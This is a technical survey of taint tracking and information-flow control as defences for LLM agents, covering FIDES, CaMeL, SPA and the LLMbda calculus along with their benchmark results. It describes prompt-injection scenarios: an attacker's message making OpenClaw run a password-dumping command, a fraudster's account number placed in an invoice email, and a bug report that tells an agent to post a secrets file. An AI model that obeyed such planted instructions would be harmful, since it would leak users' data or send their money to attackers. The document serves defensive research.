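# Which inputs affect a language model's actions: what taint analysis of code can and cannot show

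## Reaching a prompt and being used by the model

Taint analysis follows data through a computer program. An analyst identifies where untrusted or secret data enters. A tool marks that data and carries the marks wherever the program copies the data or computes with it. If a marked value reaches an operation that could do harm, the tool reports it. Security engineers use taint analysis to find, for example, web forms whose text ends up in a database command.

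Many programs now put emails, web pages or calendar entries into a prompt for a large language model and act on the model's output, sometimes by running a command or moving money. An auditor of such a program will want to know which inputs affected the action. Taint analysis can follow an email as far as the prompt, but after that it can only treat everything in the prompt as reaching the output, including text the model appears to have ignored. Whether this result is wrong depends on what "affected" means, and the word has at least five meanings that give different answers.

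### Sources, sinks and labels

A source is a place where marked data enters, and a sink is an operation whose misuse would do harm, such as sending mail or running code. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026; NL/PL stands for natural language and programming language) describes a real source and sink in OpenClaw, a widely used personal AI assistant. The source is a message from an attacker that contains a shell command for printing the machine's password file. OpenClaw puts the message into a prompt. If the model turns it into a request to run the command, OpenClaw passes that request to the sink, a function that starts other programs, and the passwords leak.

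A label is a mark that records how trusted a value's origins are (integrity) or how secret they are (confidentiality). *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives the rule for labelling the result when a program combines two values. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label that stands above both, called their join, and the result gets the join of the two values' labels. Denning's example is a database of medical, financial and criminal records. A value computed from a medical record and a financial one is labelled both medical and financial, and it may flow only to places whose labels include both. Information-flow control means tracking labels this way and blocking operations whose labels break a policy.

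A static analysis follows labels through the program's text and covers all runs at once. A dynamic analysis carries the labels along while the program runs, so it sees the actual values, but only those of that run. Denning saw a weakness in run-time checking. A program that holds a secret number can deliberately break the rules that many times, and the program's owner can then learn the number by counting the blocked operations in the log.

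Copying and arithmetic cause explicit flows. Branches also cause flows, which are harder to catch. Suppose x is either 0 or 1, and a program sets y to 1 and then, if x is 0, sets y to 0. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) uses this case to show that y ends up equal to x although no statement copies x. The usual remedy is to label the program's current position, so that any variable assigned inside a branch on x picks up x's label.

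For dynamic tracking that remedy falls short, because a branch that the program skips assigns nothing and so labels nothing. Denning gives an example with a secret value a and two variables, b and c, that both start as false:

- if a is false, the program sets c to true;
- then, if c is false, it sets b to true.

When a is true, the program skips the first step, so c stays false and unlabelled. The second step then sets b to true without any label from a. When a is false, c becomes true and carries the label, but the program skips the second step, so b stays false and unlabelled. In both cases b equals a but has no label from it. Denning's solution was for the compiler to insert label updates for branches not taken. Some taint trackers leave branches out altogether because earlier attempts to include them marked so much data that precision fell dramatically, according to Hough and Bell in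 *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*.

A tool also has to handle functions whose code is unavailable or would take too much computation to analyse. For these it relies on a summary of which inputs the outputs depend on. Denning and Denning handled library functions such as sorting and logarithms in the simplest way, by labelling the result with the join of all the arguments' labels. Programmers have since written more exact summaries for web requests, the Android system and calls between programming languages. Nobody can write one for a language model by reading its code. CodeQL and Semgrep, two mature taint analysis tools, treat a model's answer as opaque, so they lose track of every flow that passes through it.

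### Marked although always zero

After the statement `y = x - x`, y is zero whatever x is, so it holds no information about x. A taint analysis still marks y if x is marked. In Denning's model, this follows from the join rule, which determines the result's label from the operands' labels regardless of the operation, so `x - x` and `x + x` get the same label.

A programmer could add a special rule for subtracting a value from itself, but it would not help with `(x*x + x) mod 2`, which is also zero for every whole number, and there is always another such expression. Denning and Denning showed that exact dependence is undecidable for programs in general, so no set of rules can cover every case. In essence, they take any program P and write a new one that runs P and, once P has finished, copies a secret into y. The secret flows into y only if P finishes. A tool that always identified flows correctly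 could therefore determine, for every P, whether P ever finishes, which is the halting problem, and no procedure can solve it.

They replaced the question with the easier one of which flows the program's text specifies, whether or not any run can carry them out. Their method therefore rejects a program that copies a secret only when x is both zero and not zero, which can never happen. Reporting a flow that cannot happen is called a spurious flow, and the opposite error, failing to report a real use, is called a miss. Security analysts mostly prefer spurious flows to misses, but this preference leads to label creep, the build-up of restrictive labels on data that the labelled inputs did not affect.

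In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) complained that flow analysis leaves the analyst with many cases that cannot occur, and proposed to begin by stating what must not affect what. They defined noninterference for a system that takes commands from several users. One group does not interfere with a second if, for any history of commands, deleting all of the first group's commands and running the system again leaves the second group's outputs exactly the same. By this standard, the taint report on y is false for the statement `y = x - x`, because changing x does not change y.

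Noninterference is still a yes-or-no property, so a single bit of influence violates it as surely as full control does. James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song measured the amount of influence instead in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (2009). Network servers often use incoming data to select which of a few routines to run next, and a taint tool reports a hijacking because marked data affects where the program goes. They estimated how many different values an attacker could produce at that point and took the base-two logarithm, which gives the influence in bits. A choice among eight routines is three bits, while free choice of a 32-bit address is 32 bits. They tested the measure on servers of the kind that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms had attacked, and it distinguished the real attacks from the false alarms.

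### Inside a model call

A call site is a point where a program calls a model. The program usually builds the prompt by filling the placeholders in a template with values such as a user's question or a retrieved document. Xu and colleagues write the output as *o* = *M*(*T*[*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ]), where *M* is the model, *T* is the template and each *p* is the value in one placeholder.

The model cuts the finished prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. It then updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to every token's list a weighted mixture drawn from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

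*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention is the only operation that moves information between positions in a standard model. The formula for the attention weights gives every earlier token a positive share, though often a tiny one. Some models limit certain layers to a window of recent tokens, but information can still travel across the prompt in several hops. Every prompt token therefore has a path to every output token. Running an ordinary taint tool on the code that computes the model would add nothing, because that code performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the text is about, and the marks would spread over everything.

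Whether one passage of a prompt matters is decidable in principle, because a fixed model has a finite vocabulary, a limit on prompt length and a computation that always ends. An auditor could substitute every possible alternative for the passage and compare the output probabilities. But a passage of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000²⁰ alternatives, about 10⁹⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the result would hold only for one wording of the rest of the prompt. The auditor could stop as soon as one alternative changed the output, since that would prove that the passage matters, but would have to test every alternative to prove that it doesn't.

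### An invoice, an email and a calendar entry

Suppose an assistant has to pay a printing firm's invoice. The program loads an email and a calendar entry. The email contains a request for 1,240 euros by 12 June, an account number, and the closing line "Have a good weekend". The calendar entry contains the note "Printer's invoice due 12 June", a list of guests, and a reminder switch that can only be on or off. The program pastes the email, the note and the state of the switch into the prompt. It leaves out the guest list because it adds that only for meetings, and this entry isn't one. The model outputs an instruction to pay 1,240 euros to the given account on 12 June, and the program makes the payment. Which of these inputs affected the payment?

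Syntactic reachability means that the program contains a path from an input to an output, whatever the values are. All the pieces have such a path. Even the guest list has one, because the code has a branch that would put it into the prompt, and a static analysis has to allow for that branch.

Distributional dependence means that changing the input changes the probabilities of the model's outputs, however slightly. This definition excludes the guest list, whose text never reached the model, but includes "Have a good weekend". Replacing that phrase with "Kind regards" might move the probability of the same payment instruction from 0.9971 to 0.9970.

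An input has possible influence if some other value of it would change the action. The email's closing line has possible influence if the model is open to prompt injection, in which text the model reads gets it to follow the text's author instead of the user. Whoever writes the email could end it with an order to pay a different account. The reminder switch has no possible influence if the payment is the same whether the switch is "on" or "off", because the program allows no other value.

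An input is visibly used when someone reading both the input and the output can tell that the output copies or transforms the input's content, or that the content decided the output. The account number and the date in the calendar note both appear in the payment, but nothing in the payment reflects the closing line.

Actual use means that the input's present value made a difference to this particular action. The account number made a difference, but the calendar note did not, because without it the model would have found 12 June in the email. The date in the email made no difference either, because the note would have supplied it. Neither date meets this definition, even though a reader can see that both contributed to the payment.

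| Piece of input | Syntactic reachability | Distributional dependence | Possible influence | Visible use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account number in the email | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Calendar note with the due date | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Closing line of the email | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reminder switch | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Guest list | yes | no | no | no | no |

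The notions nest neatly in this example because of the pieces chosen, but they don't always. A remark in the email about the firm's cash troubles, for instance, might lead the model to pay a day early. That would be actual use without visible use, because no one reading the payment would guess why it was early.

Actual use is also the least settled of the five, because whether an input made a difference depends on what it is compared with. Deleting the calendar note does not change the payment, but changing the note's date to 1 July might well do so, because the model would then have two dates to choose between. An auditor has to specify the alternative and hold the random choice of tokens fixed, since otherwise chance alone could produce the difference.

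### What merging all the labels gets right

Conservative merge, the cautious way to handle a model call, gives the output the combined labels of everything in the prompt. In the invoice example, it reports the account number, the note, the closing line and the switch. Those are exactly the four pieces with a "yes" under distributional dependence, and the two match in many other cases.

The strongest reason to expect it is a theorem. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different lists of numbers at the last position of the prompt, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. The proof treats the squared distance between the two lists as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere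 or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw lands in it with probability zero. It cannot be zero everywhere, because one can write down weights that give the two prompts different lists. Training begins from random weights, so the lists almost surely differ at the start, and the paper shows that no finite number of ordinary training steps can push the weights onto the thin set. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same list.

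Different internal numbers could still give equal output probabilities, so the argument needs one more step. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, under mild conditions on the weights, the output probabilities differ too. In one experiment, they told a model in its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's request) to love cats, then had it continue number sequences. A reader would see no sign of cats in the 10,000 continuations, but a search for the system prompt that best explained them found one that named cats. Across four animals and five runs each, the search recovered a prompt naming the right animal 18 times out of 20.

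Other researchers have recovered prompts directly from the probabilities. The method in *Language Model Inversion* (2023) recovered 27% of hidden prompts word for word from the next-token probabilities of Meta's Llama-2 7b. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from several successive tokens and in one case raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%. The failures to recover some prompts do not count against the theorem, which establishes that the information is present but not how hard it is to extract.

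Nikolaou and colleagues note an exception. Someone could build a model with the same numbers for two different words, and swapping those words would then change nothing. Their proof also doesn't cover quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, which is common. And if the program always picks the most probable token, a shift in that token's probability from 0.9971 to 0.9970 doesn't change the text. So conservative merge is nearly exact for the model's probabilities and somewhat less exact for the text the program receives.

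This makes a model call unlike `y = x - x`, where y depends on x only syntactically, because no value of x can affect the result. When conservative merge marks the payment as depending on the email's closing line, the mark is correct about the probabilities and as a warning about what an attacker could have written there, but wrong as an account of what the payment drew on. Whether conservative merge over-approximates, and by how much, therefore depends on how the auditor defines use.

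For secrets, distributional dependence can be the right standard, at least when an outsider can query the model many times or see its probabilities, as in the cat experiment. For attacks, the right standard is possible influence. Conservative merge overstates this influence only a little when the inputs are free text and the model is open to injection. It overstates it more when the program admits only a few values, as with the reminder switch, and Newsome, McCamant and Song devised their measure for such cases. An auditor who has to explain a single past payment needs to know about actual or visible use, and a merged label helps least with that.

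In the *Sightline* study, Xu and colleagues examined call sites from 2,103 families of open-source code repositories and found that 12–14% of placeholders left no visible trace in the output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them, or refused the request. This suggests that on a single call, conservative merge is right about visible use for roughly seven placeholders in eight, a much better record than complaints about over-tainting imply. But agents feed the output of one call into the prompt of the next, so a spurious label from the first call stays on everything that follows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state a label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels are no longer useful. It also says that for now a system can only assume that a model's output has all the labels of its input.

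The same limit is stricter for noninterference as Goguen and Meseguer define it, which requires that an input have no effect on the output. Almost everything in a prompt affects the probabilities of the model's outputs, so a designer who must rule out any effect of an email on a payment has to either keep the email out of the prompt used to decide on the payment or not let the model make that decision.

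## FIDES and CaMeL: outputs that inherit every input's label

Conservative merge causes fewer problems when each prompt contains less. Two systems from 2025, Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, use conservative merge but structure the agent so that untrusted text stays out of the prompt the model uses to choose the next action.

An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools for tasks such as reading mail or paying a bill. The model outputs either a reply to the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

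### One label for the whole conversation

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, start with the simplest way to add labels to this loop. Each message has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people who may read it. The program also keeps one label for the conversation as a whole, the context label, and updates it with every message:

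new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the new message

The sign ⊔ stands for the join. Joining trusted with untrusted gives untrusted, and joining two lists of readers gives the readers on both. The model's next output gets the context label, because the program cannot determine which messages the model used. A tool call in that output and its arguments get the same label. The tool's result gets the join of these labels with the labels of any stored data the tool read.

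Before running a tool, the program checks the call against a policy. One basic policy permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Another permits the agent to send information only to people listed as its readers. Ordinary code makes both checks, without calling a model.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which each label lists the people allowed to read the data. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both, its context label is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not answer Marco without approval. This stops a leak if the answer contains the figures. But the label would be the same if the answer said only "Thanks, I'll call you tomorrow", and the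 rule would then block the answer because of a spurious flow.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the planner's prompt

With a single context label, one untrusted email makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding data in variables. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, the program stores the data and gives the model only a variable name, such as `#read_emails-result-0.body#`, so the context label doesn't change. It does this field by field, so the model may see the amount and date of a bank transfer but only a variable name for the description.

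The model can use the variable name as an argument to a tool. Just before the call, the program replaces the name with the stored content and its label. The call and its arguments can therefore have different labels. For example, the decision to send a message can be trusted even though the message contains untrusted text.

Some tasks require reading the hidden text. Simon Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed dividing this work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but has no tools. FIDES lets its planner send a question about a variable to a quarantined model. The program stores the answer in a new variable, labelled with the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables in the question. The planner can also ask to see a variable's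 content, but the content's label then joins the context label.

CaMeL separates the two models more strictly. Its planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. An interpreter then executes the program and records which values each new value came from. It also attaches tags called capabilities, which list a value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the arguments with their capabilities and allows or denies the call.

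### The invoice in both systems

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the printer's invoice from the latest email on the date given in the calendar. The deployment treats the calendar as trusted and the bodies of emails as untrusted. With only a context label, the email's text would make the conversation untrusted and the agent could not pay. FIDES could proceed as follows:

1. The user's request enters the conversation, and the context label is trusted.
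2. The planner reads the calendar entry. The note is trusted, so the planner sees it in full, and joining its label leaves the context trusted. The planner now knows that the date is 12 June.
3. The planner fetches the email. The program hides the body in a variable, so the email's label does not join the context label.
4. The planner has the quarantined model find the amount and, in a separate question, the account number. The quarantined model reads the whole body both times, including "Have a good weekend". Here the email's label does join, and both answers are untrusted.
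5. The planner requests a payment with the date written out and two variable names. The call and the date are trusted, and the amount and account number are untrusted.

CaMeL's planner would write something like this from the request alone:

```
note = get_calendar_entry("printer's invoice")
date = query_quarantined_llm("Find the due date in [note]", Date)
email = get_last_email()
bill = query_quarantined_llm("Find the amount and account in [email]", Bill)
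send_money(bill.amount, bill.account, date)
```

When the interpreter runs it, `date` depends on the calendar and `bill` depends on the email. Neither value returns to the planner, so no label enters the planner's context.

Both systems now track influence more precisely than they could with a single merged prompt. The writer of the email cannot have chosen the payment date, since no model read the email while producing the date. But neither system separates influences within the email. The account number still has the same label as the friendly closing line, because one model read both.

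Whether the payment goes through depends on the policy. The basic FIDES policy for consequential actions would stop it because two arguments are untrusted. The policy that Costa and colleagues used for payments in their experiments checks only the label of the call, so it would allow the payment even if a fraudster had put a different account number in the email. A CaMeL policy could require the account number to come from a trusted source, and otherwise deny the payment or ask the user.

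The CaMeL paper uses a similar attack to explain why separating the two models is not enough. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) recounts the example, in which a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. An attacker who can influence the notes can have the document sent to another address. The agent takes exactly the steps the user wanted, but with the wrong recipient. Willison accepted this as a flaw in the original pattern.

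### What a short answer lets through

The quarantined model is as vulnerable to prompt injection as any other model. It has no tools, so an injected instruction cannot make it forward the user's mail, but an injection can still make its answer false. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction to return an empty summary.

A false answer can do less harm if its form is limited. FIDES can combine labels with data types, ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if one of three emails asks for a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner reads the answer. This makes the planner's context untrusted, but the answer's type limits what the emails have contributed to at most one bit. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted yes or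 no while rejecting untrusted text.

Newsome, McCamant and Song used this measure of influence for network servers. Each yes-or-no answer adds at most one bit, so ten answers in one run could let an attacker choose among as many as 1,024 courses of action. The number of bits doesn't measure the harm that each choice can do, since a single bit can decide whether to make a payment.

In one example run of FIDES, a user asks it to book a particular hotel if its rating is above 4. Only the word "true" enters the planner's prompt, and the planner then books the hotel. A fake review might lead to an undeserved booking, but it could not change the hotel or the dates, which the user had specified.

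CaMeL also restricts the form of the quarantined model's answers. If the plan asks for an email address, the model has to return one, though it may be the attacker's. If the plan branches on an answer, whoever controls the text the model reads can choose the branch, but only from those the planner wrote.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *The LLMbda Calculus* that exceptions for short answers are hard to audit. When a policy lets a yes or no through, an auditor cannot tell from the record of that run whether it was the harmless case the designer had in mind or a real leak. Costa and colleagues did not use the exception in their experiments.

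### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacker plants instructions in the data that the tools return. In this test, the attacker also knew which tools the agent had. The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1.

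With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the simple loop and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either, so the hidden variables matter mainly because they let the agent finish more tasks under those checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that o1 completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Simple loop, no checks | Simple loop with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
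|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 | 42.9 |

On average, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the simple loop under the same checks. With GPT-4o the gain was 8 points, because that model often confused the variable names or used the quarantined model inconsistently. FIDES did worse than the simple loop on travel tasks, where the policy allows many tools even after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding the text helped little.

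The count of zero successful attacks leaves out three that AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded against FIDES with checks, which Costa and colleagues removed after inspection. Across all the systems, they removed cases where the policy had blocked the attacker's call, where the policy permitted a harmless action, and where the injection changed only the text shown to the user, for example by making the agent praise a hotel. FIDES doesn't try to prevent that last kind of manipulation. The labels also suited the benchmark unusually well, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one attack used. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't test whether someone can label a real mailbox correctly.

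The completion figures have a weakness too, because the model can complete some tasks by a lucky guess. One task asks the agent to change a password if it sees a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the descriptions of the transactions, and the model changed the password only because one amount was high. The scoring counted this as a success, although the model had not read the descriptions it needed.

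CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but in later tests it left many ordinary tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reran CaMeL through an adapter and reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for its own system. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks with four newer models (Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4), which completed 13 to 17 tasks with the policy off and 4 to 6 with it on. Better models can evidently write the whole plan in advance, but the policy still forbids the same flows.

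How a policy is written can greatly affect how many tasks the agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared the FIDES policy with one of its own, also based on where data came from, in the same enforcement system. Under the FIDES policy, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time and the agent completed 33.2% of tasks. Under the paper's own policy, the figures were 0.9% and 62.5%.

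An agent can also ask a person to approve a blocked call, but each request interrupts that person. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), FIDES with o4-mini completed 75.7% of tasks with a human approval load of 36.8. A newer planner, Prudentia, completed 73.2% with a load of 19.2. Frequent requests can also weaken the protection, because people begin to approve them without reading.

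The two designs also differ in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens that an unprotected agent used, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times, because it sent the planner the full history at every step. Fake cookie banners could still mislead the protected agents about what was on the screen.

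### Use in products

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes FIDES as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report with a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The agent may obey and open the file. But the file's label makes the context private, and the comment tool accepts only public information, so the program blocks the comment or asks a person.

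Microsoft acknowledges that the propagation can be too conservative, since one untrusted report in the conversation makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes the report. By default, the framework hides untrusted text in variables. A more dangerous default is that it treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, has an experimental version of label propagation that updates a context label after every tool result but doesn't yet cover all tools.

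### Guarantees that hold for any model

Costa and colleagues treat the model as an arbitrary function from a conversation to the next message, so their guarantee doesn't depend on the model's training or its resistance to injection. Even a model that obeyed every instruction it read could not turn untrusted text into a call with a trusted label. When a call has a trusted label, an auditor can conclude that the prompt that produced it contained no untrusted text, provided that the labels were right and the policy made no exception for short answers. An untrusted label does not show that the untrusted text affected the call.

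For secrets, FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that any given sequence of tool calls have the same effect on public data, whatever the stored secrets are. This forbids copying a secret into a public message, but it allows the agent to choose between two harmless messages according to the secret, and an observer could learn something from the choice. Noninterference would prevent this too, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive, because an agent could hardly use a tool with public effects after reading anything secret.

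CaMeL's designers gave no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks. The first is the skipped branch that Denning described in 1976, which can reveal, for example, whether an account balance is above some amount. The second arises because CaMeL can retry a program that the policy has blocked, and the label tracking doesn't cover the retry code. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit. An email alone could not make CaMeL write such a program, because the planner never reads the email, but a faulty planner could write one. Garby and colleagues designed a language with a machine-checked proof that covers such programs.

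Checking calls only as they happen also has a practical disadvantage, because a plan can fail at its last step after all the earlier work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. This check can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring a security team's approval before a computer is isolated. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of the failure and can try again. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python makes such advance checks difficult, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

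### Labels that last from one request to the next

SPA, a system from August 2026, uses a language of that kind and also keeps labels between requests. Girrens and Wang (2026) use an invoice to show why it keeps them. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent stored the invoice without its label, Monday's untrusted text can affect Tuesday's payment.

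SPA calls its planner once for each request. The planner writes a complete plan from six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. A checker then works out the label of every value and rejects the plan if any call would break the policy. It checks both sides of each branch and gives every step inside the branch the condition's label. Values created inside a branch cannot be used outside it, so the language cannot express the program that leaks a secret through a skipped branch.

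After a run, SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description that the planner wrote before seeing any data. On Tuesday the planner sees only the description of Monday's result, for example that it is an invoice with an amount and an account number. It can add a step to the new plan that retrieves the invoice with its original label. The account number is therefore still untrusted, and the checker rejects the payment if the policy requires a trusted account number.

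Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-5.4-nano. They also made a second version of the benchmark by splitting each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests. The table gives the results when the planner could see the names of the installed tools.

| Test | Labels checked | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | no | 53.0% | 0.4% |
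| One request | yes | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | no | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | yes | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Writing the plan before reading any data stopped nearly all the attacks on its own. In the single-request test, label checks stopped the four attacks out of 949 that would still have succeeded, but cut completed tasks by almost half. About 53% of runs ended because the checker rejected the plan, usually for passing a tool's untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input.

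The test may understate the benefit of the labels, because its attack mostly tries to make the agent take extra steps, which a fixed plan prevents anyway. Only the labels would catch a false account number in an otherwise ordinary invoice. Girrens and Wang say that their test also hardly measures delayed attacks through stored data. Even when they let later planners see the stored values themselves, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time. The storage itself worked well. With label checks on, later plans retrieved the earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available.

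### When the next step depends on what the text says

About a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks are data-dependent, meaning no single sequence of tool calls and final reply is right for everything the data might contain. Some banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. If FIDES shows the file to the planner, the context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks any payment, but if it keeps the file hidden, the planner doesn't know what to do.

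CaMeL and SPA can handle such a task only if the planner writes a branch for each possibility in advance. They cannot carry out a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list" when the list is untrusted and could contain anything. CaMeL's planner also needs the format of a tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, had to add these formats to the tool descriptions before the agents performed reasonably well.

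This limitation is deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that recommends such designs because they prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. But people often want an agent to learn from what it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions agents that learn to use a programming interface from its web page, which means following instructions the user did not write. One solution is endorsement, in which someone authorizes the agent to treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. A digital signature on the documentation might support that decision, but it would prove only who wrote the text, which could still be wrong or harmful.

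A finer label on the model's output would also help, since the agent could then read a whole email and pick up restrictions only from the parts that affected its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers this an open problem and suggests three lines of research. The first replaces yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information the output carries about each input. The second removes or alters inputs and measures how the probabilities of the agent's actions change. The third looks inside the model for a simpler algorithm that describes what it does, so that ordinary label tracking could be applied to that algorithm. All three require deciding which pieces of the prompt get their own labels. Messages and web addresses provide ready-made boundaries, but a single email can contain both an account number that the payment needs and a closing line that it doesn't.

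## The LLMbda calculus: what labels in code can prove

Costa and colleagues proved their guarantee for one fixed planning loop. Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee for agent programs in general, including code that a model writes during the run. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in their small language, the LLMbda calculus, except those that deliberately declare untrusted data trusted.

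The language extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions and calls to them. Values can have labels, such as U for untrusted and S for secret. A value without a label is trusted and public. The main additions are:

- `@e` sends the value of `e` to the model as the next prompt, adds the response to the conversation, and runs the response as an expression of the language;
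- `fork e` runs `e` and then restores the conversation to its earlier state;
- `clear` empties the conversation;
- `l : e` adds the label `l` to the value of `e`;
- `assert l e` stops the program unless the value of `e` may flow to places labelled `l`.

A program can then call a quarantined model in one line, `fork (clear; @prompt)`. The program starts an empty conversation, gets an answer, and returns to the old conversation, which has not changed.

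The language labels conversations and responses the same way FIDES does. If a response is code, the language runs it under the response's label. Code from a model that has read an untrusted email can therefore produce only untrusted values, even if the code looks harmless.

### The label on the current point of control

For flows through branches, the language uses the usual remedy, a label on the program's current position, written *pc* for "program counter". Every new value gets at least this label. The rule for calling a function raises it. Leaving out the conversation, the rule has three premises and a conclusion:

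1. *pc* ⊢ e₁ ⇓ m : λx.b
2. *pc* ⊢ e₂ ⇓ V
3. *pc* ⊔ m ⊢ b[x := V] ⇓ W

Therefore *pc* ⊢ e₁ e₂ ⇓ W.

The sign ⇓ means "evaluates to", and the label before ⊢ is the control label during that step. First, e₁ evaluates to a function with body b and label m. Next, e₂ evaluates to the argument V. Then b runs with V in place of x, under the join of the old control label and m.

The same rule covers branches, because the language turns a condition into a function that picks one of two alternatives and has the condition's label. Suppose an agent has to tell the printing firm when it will pay, and the user's bank balance is secret:

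```
let balance = {S}: 900 in
if balance > 1240 then "We will pay today"
else "We need more time"
```

The comparison returns false, with the label S. The `if` therefore calls a function labelled S, and the chosen branch runs with S in its control label. The reply "We need more time" is then labelled S, although the programmer wrote that text without a label. An email tool that accepts only public text will reject it.

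If the third premise used *pc* instead of *pc* ⊔ m, the reply would have no label, the tool would send it, and the printer would learn that the balance is at most 1,240 euros. A program that repeated the comparison with other thresholds could reveal any whole number up to a million in 20 replies. Garby and colleagues point out that this change turns their system into plain taint tracking. They doubt that taint tracking is very useful in a language like theirs, where programs can pass functions as data and leaks through control flow can be very efficient.

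The conversation needs an extra check because a program can change it in one branch and leave it unchanged in another. Suppose a program tells the model to remember that x is false. Then, only if a secret is true, it tells the model to set x to true. It then asks for x. If the secret is false, the program skips the second message, so the conversation never picks up the secret's label S, and the unlabelled answer "false" reveals the secret. Denning's skipped branch has the same structure. To prevent this, the language stops any program that tries to prompt the model inside a branch on a secret if the conversation lacks the secret's label. But the program now stops when the secret is true and finishes when it is false, so an observer can still learn the secret from whether an answer arrives.

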